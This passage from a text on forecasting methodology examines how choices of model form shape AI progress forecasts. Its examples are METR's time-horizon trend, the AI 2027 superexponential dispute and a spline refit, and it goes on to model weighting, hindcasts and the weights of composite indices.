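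Two forecasts of AI progress from early 2025 differ partly for this reason. Jin and colleagues used their sum of logistic curves for notable AI systems to conclude that the current wave of AI was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. A month later, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fitted an exponential curve to METR's time horizons and extrapolated that AI would complete many month-long software tasks within five years.

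The two teams measured different things, so both curves could be right. But a sum of logistic curves has to slow down unless the analyst adds another wave, so Jin and colleagues' conclusion followed partly from their choice of formula. They also argued for the logistic form by showing that it fitted the number of papers on large language models with a higher $R^2$ than an exponential did. The best logistic fit could hardly have been worse, though, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is almost an exponential.

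### How METR tested its dates

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the date when the time horizon would reach a month, or 167 working hours. They tested this date against several sources of noise, with 10,000 random changes to the data for each. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the AI systems, multiplied the task lengths by random errors, and varied how the fit weighted and smoothed the data. The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

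This is a careful analysis of the inputs it varies. Kwa and colleagues warn that it excludes future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which they hold "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". Some of their other results show how large these omissions are:

- **The doubling time.** Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the trend reaches one month in 4.8 years. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon adds only 0.6.
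- **The period.** Fitting only the 2024–2025 trend, which rests on seven AI systems, puts half of the probability in 2027 or late 2026.
- **Whose time counts.** On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If a "month" means a maintainer's month, the task would take a contractor 5 to 18 months. At one doubling every 207 days, that moves the date back by 1.3 to 2.4 years.

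Kwa and colleagues also tried straight lines and hyperbolas, which fitted poorly, while the exponential had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. They decided against curves with more parameters because they had only 12 frontier systems, too few to fit them. They add that the data could not show when, or whether, growth would level off. This is a good reason not to fit a logistic curve, but using only the exponential makes the two-year interval conditional on exponential growth.

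So far, growth has been faster than the long-run trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend with newer data, follows METR's rule of leaving out AI models with horizons above 16 hours. At one doubling every 207 days, models would not have reached 16 hours until early 2027, even starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, which was already above the trend. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since then.

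### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, along with a Monte Carlo model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A critic writing as titotal objected more to the model's structure than to its parameter values. In late 2025 the forecasters answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

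The main dispute was over a "superexponential" curve, to which the model gave a weight of 45%. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $t_1$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as its predecessor, infinitely many doublings take

$$t_1 + t_1 d + t_1 d^2 + \dots = \frac{t_1}{1-d}$$

With $t_1 = 5$ and $d = 0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. Ordinary exponential growth with the same initial doubling time would raise a 15-minute horizon to 256 hours in that time. Both figures leave out the model's further assumption that AI speeds up AI research. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the curve would reach infinity on the same day even if today's AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Titotal considered this a sign that the curve was wrong.

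The forecasters correctly reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because on this curve the horizon doubles more slowly when AI is less capable. Changing only one is the same mistake as raising the ceiling of a fitted curve without moving its midpoint. But their reply defends the curve against only one test and doesn't show that growth follows it.

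The forecasters offer two arguments for the superexponential curve. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if a finite amount of computing can produce one, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Second, later doublings may be easier because long tasks depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, that carry over from one long task to another. The first argument is strong if one accepts its premises, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. The forecasters concede that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before such an AI arrives, though they think this unlikely. They now believe they should have given the superexponential curve more weight.

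The model kept $d$ at 0.9 whenever it used this curve. A sensitivity analysis of the sampled inputs would therefore have given $d$ an index of zero, although raising it to 0.95 would increase the time to infinity from 50 to 100 months. Raising it to 0.92, the forecasters' later median, would add a year.

Titotal also ran the model backwards from the present, which is called a backcast, and found that it matched the past badly. This exposed a coding error. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by 8.5. Halfway between, the program used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. The forecasters had meant to take the geometric mean of the parts above 1, which gives

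$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} = 1.87$$

The faulty formula gave values below 1 when run backwards, which implied that earlier AI had slowed researchers down. More iterations could not have revealed this error. Correcting it moved the median date back by nine months.

With the correction, the superexponential curve matches past time horizons much better, but the exponential one matches them worse. The forecasters admit that the good match is largely luck, because they hadn't tested it before publishing. They also warn against relying too much on backcasts, since the past data are sparse and noisy and come from three different sets of tasks.

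With the parameters of one forecaster, Eli Lifland, all the corrections and improvements together moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Rebuilding the model changed the forecast even more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models did, largely because it assumed less acceleration of research before that point.

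In 2026 the group began to combine three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding. Each extrapolates a different quantity: METR's time horizon, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster chooses the weights that the program uses to mix the results. This is better than depending on the time horizon alone, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found that all three gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the three versions share the rest of the model and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for each.

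### A flat stretch in METR's scale

The time horizon also comes from a model. The standard fit assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Going from 3 to 30 minutes would then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they did not allow to fall. With 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

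The range from 2 to 30 minutes spans almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at METR's original pace. Some of the new estimates for systems in this range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals accounted for the limited number of tasks and attempts, but not for the possibility that the straight line was wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was better by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their model did better than the best straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the refit doesn't overturn METR's recent results.

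Nguyen and Fithian's analysis is also not evidence against the exponential trend, because they use release dates only for plotting. Their model estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost match METR's original horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). The old plot may therefore measure ability well but have a partly misleading scale in minutes.

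The longest available tasks take people about 30 hours, so a forecast of a 167-hour horizon depends on how difficulty increases with task length in a range where there are no data. If difficulty increases little there, horizons will grow faster than ability, and if it increases steeply, they will grow more slowly. A simulation that samples only the doubling time leaves out both possibilities.

### Sampling the model itself

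An analyst can treat the model's form as another uncertain input. In the example, the program would pick the logistic or the Gompertz curve at random in each iteration and then draw that curve's parameters. The two curves' index forecasts for year 15 differ by 6.7 points. If the curves are equally likely and their forecasts have the same spread, this difference adds $(6.7/2)^2 \approx 11$ to a variance of about 26. The choice of curve would then account for 30% of the total, more than B, the curve's parameters or the goalpost, although every earlier ranking omitted it.

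That 30% depends on the equal probabilities. If the Gompertz curve had a probability of only 10%, the choice of curve would account for about 14%. Choosing which models to include is also a judgement, and an analyst who adds only curves that flatten out still assumes that growth will flatten out.

Testing the models on data that they haven't seen is a less arbitrary way to set the probabilities. The analyst fits each model to the data up to year 7, say, and calculates the logarithm $\ell_m$ of the probability density that model $m$ gives to the measurements for years 8 to 10. If $P_m$ is the model's initial probability, its new weight is

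$$W_m = \frac{P_m\, e^{\ell_m}}{\sum_j P_j\, e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose one model misses each of the three measurements by one device and another misses each by two. If both models have normal errors with a standard deviation of 3 devices, and they started equally probable, their weights become 62% and 38%. Three years of data can't move these weights much further apart, and a model that predicts well one to three years ahead may still be wrong about year 15.

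This problem is common in practice. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compared forecasting models that were nearly as accurate as the best model. On most data sets, at almost every combination of date and forecast horizon, some pair of these models disagreed by more than half of the best model's typical error. The disagreement usually grew as the models forecast further ahead. Weighting such models by accuracy would give them nearly equal weights, which would do little to help choose between their forecasts.

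The analyst should therefore also publish each model's result. In the example, "69 with a logistic curve and 76 with a Gompertz curve" is more useful than a single mixed median, because a reader with evidence about the curve can use it to choose between the results. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a systematic version, in which the analyst runs every defensible combination of choices about data and method. Researchers have done this for estimates of excess deaths, which depend on the baseline years. Five choices with three options each give 243 results. The share of results above a threshold is not a probability, because nobody has established that the combinations are equally plausible.

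### What a few past forecasts can show

A hindcast uses only the data up to some past date to forecast what happened next. If an analyst makes many hindcasts with 95% intervals, about 95% of the outcomes should fall inside them. Unlike the other checks, this one can reveal errors in the form of the model even if nobody has thought of the right form.

There are usually too few hindcasts to confirm that an interval has the right coverage. A correct 95% interval would contain five out of five independent outcomes 77% of the time, but an interval with only 80% coverage would also do so 33% of the time. It takes 14 outcomes without a miss to rule out a true coverage of 80% or less with 95% confidence, and 29 to rule out 90% or less. Misses are more informative, because a correct 95% interval would miss two or more outcomes out of five only about 2% of the time. Even a short record can therefore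 reveal intervals that are far too narrow.

In the example, the record is very short, with annual data only from years 1 to 10. A five-year hindcast from year 5 has five data points to fit and one outcome to check. A hindcast from year 4 adds little, because it predicts year 9 from nearly the same data, and most of the same shocks fall in both forecast periods. The analyst can run more hindcasts of one or two years, but these test the part of the forecast where the competing curves still agree. Other countries could provide more cases, as long as a worldwide recession or boom didn't affect them all at once.

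Hindsight is another problem. An analyst who has seen the data up to year 10 will tend to choose a model that fits that data, so refitting the model to the data up to year 5 is not a fair test. The best protection is to publish the forecast and the program before the outcome is known.

*The Customer Is the Builder* fits METR's trend to models released before coding agents changed the market and compares the predictions with later models, but rightly warns that this "cannot validate the future path". In a similar check, Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend only to systems from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, and got a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period since 2019. The difference is within the margin of error, but extrapolating the two rates over four years gives horizons that differ by a factor of 2.7.

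### Does the index measure what it names?

A forecast can predict an index accurately and still mislead people about what the index is supposed to measure. METR's tasks, for example, are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI did worse on the messier tasks than their length alone would predict, although it improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. An interval for the time horizon doesn't include this uncertainty, and widening the interval wouldn't represent it properly, because the uncertainty is about what the number means.

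People tend to read a weight of one third in a composite index as meaning that the component makes up a third of the index. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) compared the weights in six indices, including the HDI and two university rankings, with how strongly each component was related to the final scores. The two rarely matched. Their measure, the main effect, has the same formula as the first-order sensitivity index, but its variance is between countries or universities in the published data and doesn't measure uncertainty about a forecast.

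They explain the mismatch with the example of a dean who rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, the main effects are 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the other two, so publications mostly determine the ranking despite the equal weights.

Standardising the scores gives them equal variances, but correlation can still make their main effects unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are independent of both, the main effects become 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. To make all three equal, the dean would have to give publications a weight of 46% and the others 27% each. Weights that equalise the main effects don't always exist. If a component has a correlation of 0.9 with the rest of an index, its main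 effect is 0.81 even with a weight of zero. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because of correlations, often no set of non-negative weights could give components the importance that developers had stated.

The nominal weights are still useful as rates of exchange between components, for example to a government deciding where to spend money, but the main effect is more useful for explaining why one country ranks above another.

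Neither number shows which component makes a forecast uncertain. Suppose that in the example A's scores have a standard deviation of 20 between countries, B's have a standard deviation of 5, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, A would account for 94% of the index's variance between countries. Yet the forecast of B causes 36% of the uncertainty in this country's index, slightly more than A's curve. An analyst who reports that B is "the most important input" should therefore add that this means important for the accuracy of the forecast, or readers will think it describes what the index measures.
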